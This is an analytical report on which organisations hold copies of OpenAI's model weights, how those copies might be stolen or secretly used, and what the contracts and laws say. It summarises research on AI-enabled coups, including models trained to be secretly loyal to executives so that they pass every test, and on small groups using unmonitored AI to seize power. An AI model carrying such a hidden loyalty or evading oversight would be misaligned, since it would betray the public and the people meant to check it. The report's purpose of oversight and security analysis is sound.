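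Outside researchers soon found evidence that the data was real. CloudSEK, which sells monitoring for such threats, reported that the hacker had left a text file on an Oracle login server, login.us2.oraclecloud.com. It found the same address in a script Oracle had published for customers and in other companies' sign-in instructions. Five of the companies on the hacker's list also appeared in public documents that mentioned the server. A later sample of 10,000 lines contained data from more than 1,500 organizations.

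CloudSEK concluded that the server had handled real customers' logins and wasn't merely a test system. The old manuals and scripts can't show how many people still used the server in 2025, and CloudSEK had a commercial interest in reporting a large breach. But others confirmed parts of its account. Researchers at the security company Trustwave judged that the data had come directly from Oracle, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025). SecurityWeek's *Oracle Confirms Cloud Hack* reported that some of Oracle's customers also recognized their own data.

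In early April, Oracle's staff told some customers privately that an attacker had entered a "legacy environment" and taken usernames, passkeys and encrypted passwords. They said nobody had used the system for eight years, but a person familiar with the breach told Bloomberg that some of the stolen logins dated from 2024. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont heard from customers that Oracle was giving these notices only by word of mouth.

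Oracle later sent customers a written account, quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle says "obsolete servers" hacked, denies cloud breach*. The company acknowledged that a hacker had taken usernames from two "obsolete servers" but insisted that the servers had never been part of OCI. It said that the passwords on them were encrypted or scrambled and that the hacker had not entered any OCI customer's environment.

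Both sides could be largely right, because Oracle used "Oracle Cloud" to mean OCI, its current system, while Beaumont suspected that the hacker had broken into Oracle Classic, its older cloud services. Beaumont accused Oracle of choosing words that let it deny a breach. An unnamed source gave the security company CyberAngel a similar account, in which the attacker used a 2020 Java flaw to enter a shared identity service by January 2025 and Oracle noticed a possible breach in late February. In mid-April the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), still called the scope and impact "unconfirmed", but advised organizations to replace any passwords and keys that the breach might have exposed.

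Hackers also broke into a separate Oracle system for medical records after 22 January 2025. Oracle told the affected healthcare organizations that the attackers had copied patient data to an outside location. The attackers tried to extort several American medical providers.

None of these accounts mentions model weights. The attackers also entered both systems months before Oracle delivered the first racks to Abilene. If Oracle's description is accurate, the login breach did not affect the kind of cloud OpenAI rents there.

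But OpenAI depends on Oracle to report a break-in beneath OpenAI's software, where OpenAI's security staff can't look. After the login breach, Oracle flatly denied it to customers, and those it later told privately waited nearly two weeks for confirmation. A thief could copy a large model in only a few hours. OpenAI's contract may require Oracle to notify it much sooner than that two-week wait, but the companies haven't published that part of the agreement.

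## Copies and services on US government systems

A classified network has no connection to the internet, so a thief would have to carry the weights out on a drive, whereas a thief in one of Oracle's data centers could try to send them out online. The people with the best chance of taking weights from a classified network are those the government has cleared to work on its machines.

Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 on a network for US intelligence agencies in 2024. Los Alamos installed o3 on its own supercomputer in 2025, and in 2026 the Department of War agreed to use OpenAI's models through a classified cloud. A different organization probably has the weights in each case.

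### GPT-4 for intelligence agencies

In *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, Manson (2024) described a GPT-4-based model running in an isolated, or "air-gapped", cloud. The model went live on 2 May 2024. Only the US government could access the network, and about 10,000 people could in theory use the model, according to William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions.

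Microsoft worked on the system for 18 months and overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa as part of that work. Manson doesn't say whether the finished service runs there.

Since the model can't contact OpenAI's servers, Microsoft must have placed a copy of the weights inside the isolated cloud. It did so more than a year before OpenAI publicly listed weights among Microsoft's contractual rights.

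Chappell called the model "static", meaning that it could read the agencies' files but not learn from them, which is true of any model during inference. The promise that nobody would train the model on the agencies' questions was more useful, because such training might lead it to reveal secrets to someone else. Microsoft designed the isolation to protect the government's information, and it also makes the weights harder to steal.

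The intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service when Manson wrote about it. It is unclear whether they approved it, or whether Microsoft has since replaced GPT-4 with a newer model. Microsoft presumably uses cleared employees to maintain the machines. Manson describes no role for OpenAI in choosing those employees.

### Venado

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, the weights are on Venado, a supercomputer owned by the US government. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Nvidia helped design and install it, and the laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024) records its inauguration on 15 April 2024. Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU, and 920 chips with ordinary processors only. It was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025.

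This is far more computing power than one model needs. Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips have at least 96 gigabytes of fast GPU memory each. A model that takes up 1 terabyte, the size used as an illustration earlier, would need:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 96 gigabytes per chip ≈ 10.4, so 11 chips

Venado could hold more than 200 copies of such a model, though fewer when running them, because the users' text and the calculations also take up memory. The laboratory could therefore run o3 without OpenAI's data centers, and probably has enough computing power to train it further.

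The machine shares a 44,000-square-foot hall with five other supercomputers, according to Keating, who visited in January 2026 for the news site Vox. Its main processors belong to the same Grace family as those at Abilene, so the same doubt applies to how well confidential computing could protect the weights. The laboratory does not mention confidential computing in any of its statements.

### The agreement of 30 January 2025

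OpenAI announced that it would "work with Microsoft" and deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series was OpenAI's line of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The laboratory announced the same plan that day but did not mention Microsoft.

Microsoft's role in the installation is unclear. The company had an exclusive licence at the time, so OpenAI may have needed its consent. Its engineers had also put GPT-4 on an isolated network the year before, so they had relevant experience. If they helped, employees of a third organization may have handled the Los Alamos copy.

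OpenAI called the laboratories' nuclear security work "highly consequential" and attached two conditions to it: a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI did not name the reviewers or explain what would happen if they objected to a use. The conditions apply to how people use the model and do not limit who may open or copy the weights file.

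### The briefcases

According to Keating's April 2026 article in Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and several locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. OpenAI had released the model to the public about a month earlier.

Keating's account of the delivery is secondhand: he visited eight months later and does not name his source. He discloses that Vox Media has a partnership with OpenAI. The laboratory later confirmed that o3 was running on Venado by August, which is consistent with his account, but its statements don't describe how the model got there.

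Carrying the weights by hand avoided sending them over a network where someone could intercept them. It also let OpenAI know exactly how many copies it had handed over, though the number after that depended on the laboratory.

A lock and an armed escort protect a drive only during the journey. Encrypting the drive and controlling the key would protect it for longer, but Keating does not report whether OpenAI did this. The key would also have to be available inside Venado's isolated network, because Venado can't contact an OpenAI server in California for approval each time the model restarts. OpenAI would have to give the laboratory the key, send someone to enter it, or leave a guarded device on site that releases it only to approved software.

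It is also unclear what happened to the briefcases. The representative may have taken the drives home after the installation. If the laboratory kept them, it has at least one copy of the weights outside the supercomputer.

### The move to a classified network

Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote on 28 August 2025 that Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year" and was now running o3. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratory, published almost the same text. Keating dates the move to August. The laboratory had planned the move from the start.

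The date of Venado's move to the classified network affects how many people could have reached the weights. If the laboratory moved the machine before May, the weights went straight onto that network. If the move took place in August, o3 spent up to three months on a less restricted network. Keating writes that researchers first used the system for a wide range of science and that the move cut off some of their projects. Some of those researchers may have lacked clearances.

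The laboratory moved the machine, and its statement is closer to the events. But "earlier this year" could mean a few weeks earlier, so both accounts may be right.

Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the model and use it from their desktop computers much as anyone else uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that demand was overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

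Most of these users never handle the weights. Sandia National Laboratories has a separate service in Microsoft's cloud for "sensitive unclassified questions", according to its *SandiaAI chat*.

### Who could reach the file

Triad National Security, the contractor that manages Los Alamos, employs the people with the most direct access to the weights. The laboratory has around 18,000 employees, but relatively few have the administrator rights or physical access needed to reach the weights file.

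Engineers from HPE or Nvidia may also service Venado. They would be partner personnel too, even though neither company has a known agreement with OpenAI about the machine.

Backups could give more people access to the weights. Keating saw a large robotic library of magnetic tapes that hold nuclear information too sensitive for an accessible network. If the laboratory backs up Venado to tape, it may have archived the weights too, though neither Keating nor the laboratory reports this.

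Everyone with this kind of access to a classified machine normally needs a clearance. The Department of Energy grants its own, at two main levels called L and Q. Q is the higher, and the department requires it for the most sensitive information about nuclear weapons. Applicants must normally be US citizens. In general, a person gets access to classified information as follows:

1. The laboratory, or a company working for it, asks the government to clear an employee whose job requires it.
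2. Investigators look into the employee's finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and past conduct, and the department decides whether to grant the clearance.
3. Someone responsible for the information decides whether the employee needs it for official work. This is the "need to know" test, and a clearance alone does not satisfy it.
4. An administrator creates an account that can open the relevant files or run the relevant programs.

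OpenAI has no role in this process unless its agreement with the laboratory gives it one. A Los Alamos administrator could therefore have every permission the government requires without OpenAI knowing about them.

Investigators also judge whether someone will keep the government's secrets, which is different from protecting a company's property. The weights of o3 are a commercial secret, and OpenAI made them without using the laboratory's weapons data. When the file is put on a classified machine, it becomes subject to that machine's security rules. These should stop people from taking the file out of the building, but they don't determine what the laboratory may do with it inside.

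Suppose an administrator copies o3 from Venado to another classified supercomputer at Los Alamos so that a weapons team can use it there, and that everyone involved has a Q clearance and needs the model for an official project. The copy might not break any security rules. Whether it breaks an agreement depends on what OpenAI and the laboratory signed.

Clearances still provide considerable protection. The government investigates these employees more thoroughly than most cloud companies investigate theirs, and Los Alamos has decades of practice at keeping foreign spies away from its computers. An outsider would probably find o3 harder to steal there than from a commercial data center.

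### The missing terms

OpenAI and the laboratory have announced their agreement but have not published its text. Their announcements leave out several terms that would normally matter to a company handing over its weights:

- **Copying.** The announcements refer to one machine, Venado. They don't limit the laboratory to one copy, or prohibit Livermore and Sandia from having their own.
- **Fine-tuning.** Keating writes that data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests is "now training data for artificial intelligence", but he doesn't name the model. The laboratory may be training its own models, or it may be training o3 further. In the second case the new weights could themselves reveal weapons data. The government might then classify them, and OpenAI couldn't take them back without its permission.
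- **Updates.** OpenAI can't send a new version over the internet. It or the laboratory has to bring the files in physically or through a controlled transfer system. The same is true of a repair to a faulty safeguard.
- **Logs.** Administrators of a classified system normally record who logs in and which files they open. The agreement may let OpenAI's cleared researchers see some of these records, but neither side has announced such a right.
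- **Return or deletion.** Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years, Keating reports. Venado dates from 2024, so the laboratory may retire it between 2027 and 2029. Laboratories usually destroy drives from classified machines, which would dispose of the weights on them but not of any copies elsewhere.

The actual agreement may cover all of this in detail. OpenAI had good reason to insist on such terms, because it thought the weights were valuable enough to send with armed guards.

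A later agreement with the Department of Energy doesn't provide the missing details. In December, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding that creates a framework for sharing information and leaves specific projects to "follow-on agreements". OpenAI mentioned Venado in the announcement only as an example of work it had already done.

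### Newer models and machines

The laboratory named o3 as the model on Venado, but NNSA (2025) wrote "o-series reasoning models", and OpenAI's December announcement also used the plural. Venado may therefore have held more than one OpenAI model by the end of 2025, perhaps including a smaller one from the same series.

None of these announcements reports a delivery of GPT-5 or GPT-6. If Venado still has only o3, its copy has become a less attractive target, because OpenAI's newer models are much more capable. Los Alamos would also have a reason to ask for a replacement.

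The laboratory is getting two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision. One is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Keating expected both to start work in the summer of 2026, but in mid-July NNSA (2026) still described them as planned. HPE will build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

OpenAI's models may eventually run on these machines too. In August 2025 the laboratory linked its future AI computing to an expanded collaboration with Nvidia and OpenAI. This shows interest but is not a commitment to install any particular model. If the laboratory installed a model on the machine for less sensitive science, more people without clearances might be able to use it and perhaps administer it.

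### The Department of War's agreement

OpenAI agreed to a different arrangement with the military on 27 February 2026 and published its account of the agreement the next day. The deployment is "cloud-only", which OpenAI contrasted with using "edge devices", computers that run a model in the field, such as those aboard a drone.

OpenAI said it avoids edge devices because of the risk of autonomous weapons. The restriction also protects the weights by keeping them inside secured data centers rather than on drones or vehicles that an enemy could capture.

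OpenAI wrote that it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. It runs and can update the classifiers, and it promised not to supply "guardrails off" models. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The company can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

This gives OpenAI more influence than it is known to have at Los Alamos. For example, if the classifiers detect someone using a model for mass surveillance, OpenAI could tighten them. At Los Alamos, the only published safeguards are the review of uses and the advice from cleared researchers.

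OpenAI's account includes a passage from the contract that allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and sets limits on weapons and surveillance. In an update on 2 March, OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. That promise concerns OpenAI's own services and doesn't obviously apply to the model that Microsoft runs for intelligence agencies.

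The published contract language doesn't cover possession of the weights, who controls the encryption key, or whether the government may demand a copy.

### What the contract papers show

More of the contract became public in September, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article draws on more than 400 pages of documents obtained by the news site through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The documents concern the military's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million when signed in July 2025. They include OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 for classified networks.

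The government blacked out many passages, so the papers test only some of OpenAI's claims:

| OpenAI's claim | What The Intercept found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government | The amendment provides for engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands | Supported, though the reported clause doesn't mention clearances |
| Cleared safety researchers are in the loop | The Intercept reports no clause about them | Unconfirmed |
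| OpenAI runs the safety stack | A section titled "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out | Impossible to check |
| The deployment is cloud-only | The Intercept reports no clause on this | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI won't supply "guardrails off" models | One version of the contract asks for "minimal refusal rates" | Disputed |

The "System Oversight" section is modest evidence in OpenAI's favor. The papers released so far for Google and xAI don't have one, which suggests that OpenAI negotiated something extra. But the heading alone doesn't show whether the section gives OpenAI the right to monitor the system or describes how the government monitors it.

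The reported clause has the engineers help government employees set up and use the system. It doesn't give them authority to stop a use they object to, though "in the loop" might suggest it does. Such authority could be in the blacked-out passages.

The dispute about refusals is harder to settle. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the phrase about refusals appears in version P00003 of the contract. On 6 February, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document indicating that OpenAI accepted P00003. OpenAI replied that it had rejected the phrase, the department had removed it, and The Intercept had received an earlier draft.

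The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the released papers is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Department of Defense needed more time to investigate. The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles as training data.

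Both accounts could be accurate if the government released an early draft of P00003 and OpenAI signed a later one. The signed text would show whether this happened, but OpenAI has not published it. The papers still show that the department wanted a model that would rarely refuse, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department.

This request matters for the weights because a model's refusals come partly from its training. OpenAI could reduce refusals by loosening the classifiers around the model, which would leave the weights unchanged. Or it could train a special version that refuses fewer dangerous requests, which would create a new weights file. That file would be more useful to a thief than the ordinary one because the thief would not have to spend time removing the safeguards.

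All four companies' contracts also refer to the "iterative refinement" of their models for uses such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. The Pentagon may give the companies test data and briefings to help with this. If OpenAI trains a model on sensitive military data, the resulting weights may need the same protection as the data, as they would at Los Alamos.

### Whose cloud holds the weights

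Amazon's cloud is the most likely outside host of OpenAI's model weights for US government use. On 17 March 2026, OpenAI said it had signed a deal to sell its models to US defense and other government agencies through Amazon's cloud company, for both classified and unclassified work. CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* reports that the deal lets OpenAI support the Pentagon under the February agreement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*, citing The Information, reports that the companies signed the Amazon deal the week before the announcement.

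CNA writes that, after OpenAI's restructuring in autumn 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to an exception to Microsoft's exclusivity that let rival clouds sell OpenAI's models to national security customers. OpenAI could therefore use Amazon's cloud for the Pentagon several weeks before the April amendment opened other clouds to all its customers.

Amazon was also a practical choice because it had already worked with Anthropic and the data-analysis company Palantir to put the Claude models on classified military systems. Until OpenAI and others arrived, Claude was the only AI system working in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Mint's *OpenAI signs pact to sell AI models to US defence agencies*. That doesn't include the o3 copy at Los Alamos, which is on an Energy Department machine.

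Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Bloomberg in March that the department was bringing several language models into "the appropriate government-owned environments", Mint reports. If the government owns the machines, it may physically possess the weights. But "government-owned" may also mean a protected account that belongs to the department on Amazon's machines. Amazon's staff would then operate the equipment, and the department would control who uses the account.

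"Cloud-only" rules out deployment on drones and other field equipment, but the department could still hold a copy in a government-owned cloud. OpenAI's description therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that the department has no copy of its own.

Microsoft could have a second set of weights on the Pentagon's classified networks. It was among the companies that signed agreements for those networks in May, and it can offer OpenAI's models under its own licence, without going through OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon. The broadcaster DW reported the agreements but not which models Microsoft agreed to supply.

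The Amazon deal also leaves it unclear how OpenAI operates its safety stack. OpenAI says that it runs the Pentagon's classifiers itself, but its employees can't log in to Amazon's commercial Bedrock service. The classified service may work differently and give cleared OpenAI engineers their own access. Or OpenAI may send new classifiers to AWS for its employees to install, in which case OpenAI would decide what the safeguards do but depend on Amazon to put them into operation.

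By September, The Intercept was describing AI tools from these contracts as deployed across the department's classified networks. If OpenAI's tools run on Amazon's machines, AWS employees with security clearances are the partner staff most likely to have access to the weights. Amazon has published its "zero operator access" design for Bedrock's Mantle system, but neither the March reports nor OpenAI's account of the February agreement establishes whether the classified service uses it.

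## Whether a holder could use a model without OpenAI's knowledge

A holder can misuse a model without stealing it. Microsoft and Los Alamos can run their copies without contacting OpenAI, so measures that stop someone from taking the weights out of the building don't restrict how either organization uses them there. Whether OpenAI would find out depends mainly on who records the model's use and who can read the records.

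### Why secret use could matter

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe the most serious danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought. Their argument has roughly four premises:

- People who seize power have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse.
- Future AI systems could do much of the helpers' work.
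- A few people at an AI company or in a government could gain sole control of the most capable systems.
- If nobody else can see what those people ask the systems to do, nobody will know to stop them.

A head of state could replace soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A developer's executives could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it passes every test but later acts on their behalf. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to a system that is better than any human at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking.

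*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on models that AI companies use internally, describes a similar scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually start using it for their own ends. The paper notes that insiders or outsiders who extracted the model could do the same. A holder already has the weights, so it wouldn't need to extract them.

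Davidson and colleagues want developers to log how people use their most capable models and to require more than one person's approval for the riskiest access. They also recommend testing models for secret loyalties and sharing advanced systems with several independent organizations, so that no single group has exclusive access.

A service's log records only requests to that service. If an outside organization has the weights, someone could copy them to another machine and run them there, and the log would not show it.

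### The test in India

Microsoft has already used an OpenAI model without an approval it was supposed to get. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft later wrote that they had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and that GPT-4 had gone through this process.

In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in an article that NZ Herald republished. He had heard that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

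According to a copy of the article on The Lowdown Blog (2024), Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After publication, Microsoft did "more research", found that Bing had run a small trial, and confirmed Kokotajlo's account. Shaw may have had bad information, but Microsoft still initially gave the wrong answer about which model it had shown to the public two years earlier, so OpenAI could not safely have relied on asking Microsoft.

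Some people at OpenAI may have known about the test in advance. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. This fits Kokotajlo's account if someone at OpenAI objected to the plan and the safety board learned only later that Microsoft had carried it out.

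*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test. OpenAI's managers could therefore know about a holder's use of a model without the directors knowing.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Microsoft had a worse motive than improving its search engine. The test came to light because it involved the public. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently come across the chatbot months before it became famous. If a dozen engineers had used the same model privately, customers would not have seen it and could not have reported it.

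### What each organization could do

Microsoft has the weights, the computing power and rights to the code for training a model further. In 2023 only "a select few teams" at Microsoft had access to the weights and code of OpenAI's models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Lokmat Times. The report relied on unnamed people and may be out of date, but it is more direct evidence that Microsoft's engineers could open the files than the licence announcements are.

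OpenAI can see little of what happens on Foundry, because Microsoft promises customers that their prompts and the model's answers are "NOT available to OpenAI". Microsoft (2024) also promised not to disclose prompts and responses from its Copilot products to third parties without the customer's permission.

Customers with very sensitive data can also ask Microsoft not to store suspicious conversations for its misuse reviewers. If Microsoft agrees, the "ContentLogging" setting in the customer's account is "false". Automated programs may still check the text as it passes through, and Microsoft can restrict a customer whose use looks abusive. But Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review.

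Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want this privacy. The monitoring applies only to customers' use of the service, so it might not cover a Microsoft engineer who loaded the weights onto a separate test machine.

OpenAI promised to review use cases at Los Alamos, which means approving a purpose, such as studying how plutonium ages. The review doesn't show OpenAI what a scientist then asks the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory said that by August 2025 the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications". That figure isn't limited to the copy on Venado, but it gives an idea of how much work a thorough review would take.

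Secret use would not require much computing power by these organizations' standards. In the test of a 229-billion-weight model described earlier, one server with eight GPUs produced about 6,000 tokens per second. Nine such servers have 72 GPUs, as many as one of the racks at Abilene:

9 servers × 6,000 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 4.7 billion tokens per day

That is around 3.5 billion words. A larger model would be slower, and a reasoning model uses many of its tokens to work through a problem before it answers. But 72 GPUs are only 0.14 percent of the GPUs in a building with 50,000, so a manager who looked only at the building's total electricity use would probably not notice them.

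| Organization | Has its own copy? | Has the computing power? | Could alter the model or remove safeguards? | Keeps its own logs? | Can OpenAI see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for Foundry; for its engineers' own use, not public | Not customers' prompts and answers; for its engineers' own use, not public |
| Amazon | Probably | Yes | Probably able to; permission unclear | Yes, for some suspicious traffic | Unclear; requests don't pass through OpenAI's API |
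| Oracle, at Abilene | No, it hosts OpenAI's copy | Yes | Only by breaking into OpenAI's servers | Yes, of staff access to its management network | No such right announced, but OpenAI can log use of the model itself |
| Los Alamos | Yes | Yes | Probably able to; permission not public | Probably | Not public |
| Department of War | Probably not | Yes, through a cloud company | Probably not alone, if OpenAI runs the classifiers | Unclear | Probably some, through the classifiers; the terms are not public |

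Microsoft and Los Alamos are the clearest cases of organizations that could use a model without OpenAI noticing, and Amazon may well be another. Oracle's staff, by contrast, would first have to get the weights out of a system that OpenAI runs.

Even a willing holder would have trouble keeping OpenAI informed about model use in Microsoft's isolated cloud for intelligence agencies. The service can't send automatic reports over the internet, and someone would have to check any exported log for secrets.

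### Authorized use, rogue employees and leaders

Most of the use that OpenAI can't see is probably legitimate. For example, a scientist at Los Alamos may ask o3 about a classified experiment for a project that both organizations have approved. OpenAI doesn't learn the question, and perhaps shouldn't. It could still ask the laboratory for less sensitive information, such as how many people use the model, how much computing power they use and whether anyone has trained it further. This information wouldn't reveal a weapons design, but a sudden change in it would give OpenAI a reason to ask why.

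Misuse by one employee is different because the employer also wants to prevent it. Suppose a Microsoft engineer wants to run a model without its safeguards to look for weaknesses in a bank's computers. If a colleague has to approve access to the weights and a separate team keeps the log, the engineer has to deceive both or find an accomplice. OpenAI needs confidence that Microsoft checks the log, but doesn't need to see it.

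These rules offer little protection if the organization's leaders order the misuse. A chief executive who wants access can choose two subordinates as the approvers, replace any who object, and describe the work as a confidential research project. The leaders may also control the log, and could limit who reads it or have it deleted. At a government laboratory, an employee with doubts might break the law by telling OpenAI about the project.

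To detect misuse by leaders, someone outside their control needs a copy of the records. OpenAI could also use confidential computing to ensure that the model runs only when its use is recorded. OpenAI's key service would release the key that decrypts the weights only to an agreed program that records when the model runs and how much output it produces. The program would send OpenAI a signed summary, without the users' text, and would have to renew its permission every few weeks.

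The holder's leaders could then turn off the recording only by giving up the model or breaking the hardware's protection. On a classified network, a guarded device in the building could hold the key, and OpenAI's cleared staff could visit to inspect it. The method would not cover decrypted copies that a holder already has. Microsoft might also refuse it, since its licence covers the weights and the code that runs them. OpenAI has not announced such an arrangement with any holder.

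### Reasons to be less worried

A holder's copy may be too old to give anyone much power. The argument about coups depends on a group having far better AI than everyone else. Los Alamos has o3, which OpenAI also released to the public, and anyone the laboratory threatened could defend themselves with newer models. The laboratory's main advantages would be secrecy and the ability to remove safeguards.

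This is a good reason not to worry much about o3, but it would weaken if OpenAI gave the laboratory a newer model. It is already weaker for Microsoft. New products normally launch there first, and it had an early version of GPT-4 before the public did. Amazon's Bedrock also offers recent models, including one designed to find exploitable flaws in software, though other people can use many of them too.

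Holders also have a lot to lose. A scandal over misuse would damage Microsoft's cloud business and its investment in OpenAI. OpenAI could sue a company that broke its contract, or stop supplying it with new models. These risks should discourage most ordinary abuses. But OpenAI has to discover a breach before it can respond, and ending a contract doesn't erase the holder's copy of the weights. The threat of a lawsuit would also do little to deter leaders who expected to control the courts. The contract would be a much better safeguard if it gave OpenAI the right to inspect the holder's records.

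Employees may refuse to take part, or tell someone. The public knows about the test in India partly because Kokotajlo spoke to a newspaper. His example is only partly encouraging, since he spoke about two years after the test and worked for OpenAI rather than the holder. Davidson and colleagues also expect this protection to weaken as AI systems do more of the work, because fewer people will be in a position to object.

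Having several holders could make a seizure of power less likely. If only OpenAI had its models, its executives would be the small group with exclusive access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that AI companies could acquire abilities once held by states, without the democratic checks that states have. An organization with its own copy could keep using the model if OpenAI tried to cut it off, and could test the weights for hidden behavior that OpenAI had missed or planted. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend sharing advanced systems.

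This would work only if the holders were independent and had comparable models. Microsoft's shareholding and Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI give both companies some reason to avoid a public fight, but their size makes them hard for OpenAI to intimidate. If OpenAI had trained a loyalty into the model, every holder would have the same compromised model, and Microsoft's scans for tampering wouldn't necessarily find the loyalty. OpenAI could also keep its best models for internal use and leave the holders with older ones.

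This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that old copies are harmless. If o3 is too weak to help Los Alamos's leaders seize power, it is probably also too weak to help them resist someone with OpenAI's latest model. Microsoft could misuse its copies if they were good enough to act as a check on OpenAI. Sharing the newest models would reduce OpenAI's advantage, but someone would then have to watch the leaders of another organization.

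## What the law requires of OpenAI and of its partners

California, New York and the European Union have laws on the most capable AI models that put duties on the company that trains a model or brings it to market. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Los Alamos therefore have few duties under these laws for the OpenAI weights on their machines. Any legal protection for those weights comes mostly from OpenAI's own duties.

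### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a figure BillTrack50's summary also gives. OpenAI's revenue is far above that.

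A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and OpenAI has published one. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The duty presumably covers theft both by an Oracle technician, who would be an external party, and by a contractor in OpenAI's own office, who would be an internal one. But the law requires a description and sets no minimum level of security. It doesn't mention cloud companies or data centers, so a framework that describes only OpenAI's own controls might well comply.

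OpenAI would take on more legal risk by being specific. The law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI falsely wrote that two people must approve any Oracle employee's access to the weights, the state could sue.

The law doesn't define "unreleased", which could describe either the weights or the model. Anyone can pay to use GPT-6 Astra, for example, but OpenAI has not released its weights. If the word describes the weights, the duty covers every closed model, including the copies served through Microsoft's Foundry and Amazon's Bedrock. If it describes the model, the duty covers only models that outsiders can't yet use, such as the research models on Azure and at Abilene. The first reading fits the wording better, because the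 law refers to unreleased weights.

California's *SB 53* also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but unauthorized access to the weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury.

The law's whistleblower protection is also narrow, covering only those employees of a frontier developer whose jobs involve managing these risks. An Oracle technician who saw a colleague copying a drive and reported it would have to rely on other laws for protection against being fired.

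### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. As in California, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

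The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic institutions. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the attorney general can enforce some of its duties, according to Davis Polk.

The amendment probably weakened the law's reporting requirement for stolen weights. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which appears to describe the earlier text, lists unauthorized access to a model's weights among the "safety incidents" that a developer would have to report. The final version uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and appears to define it as California does, so a developer would no longer have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

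New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's 15 days. Developers have 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### The EU AI Act

European law is the only one of the three that directly addresses the buildings. The AI Act imposes duties on a "provider", a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

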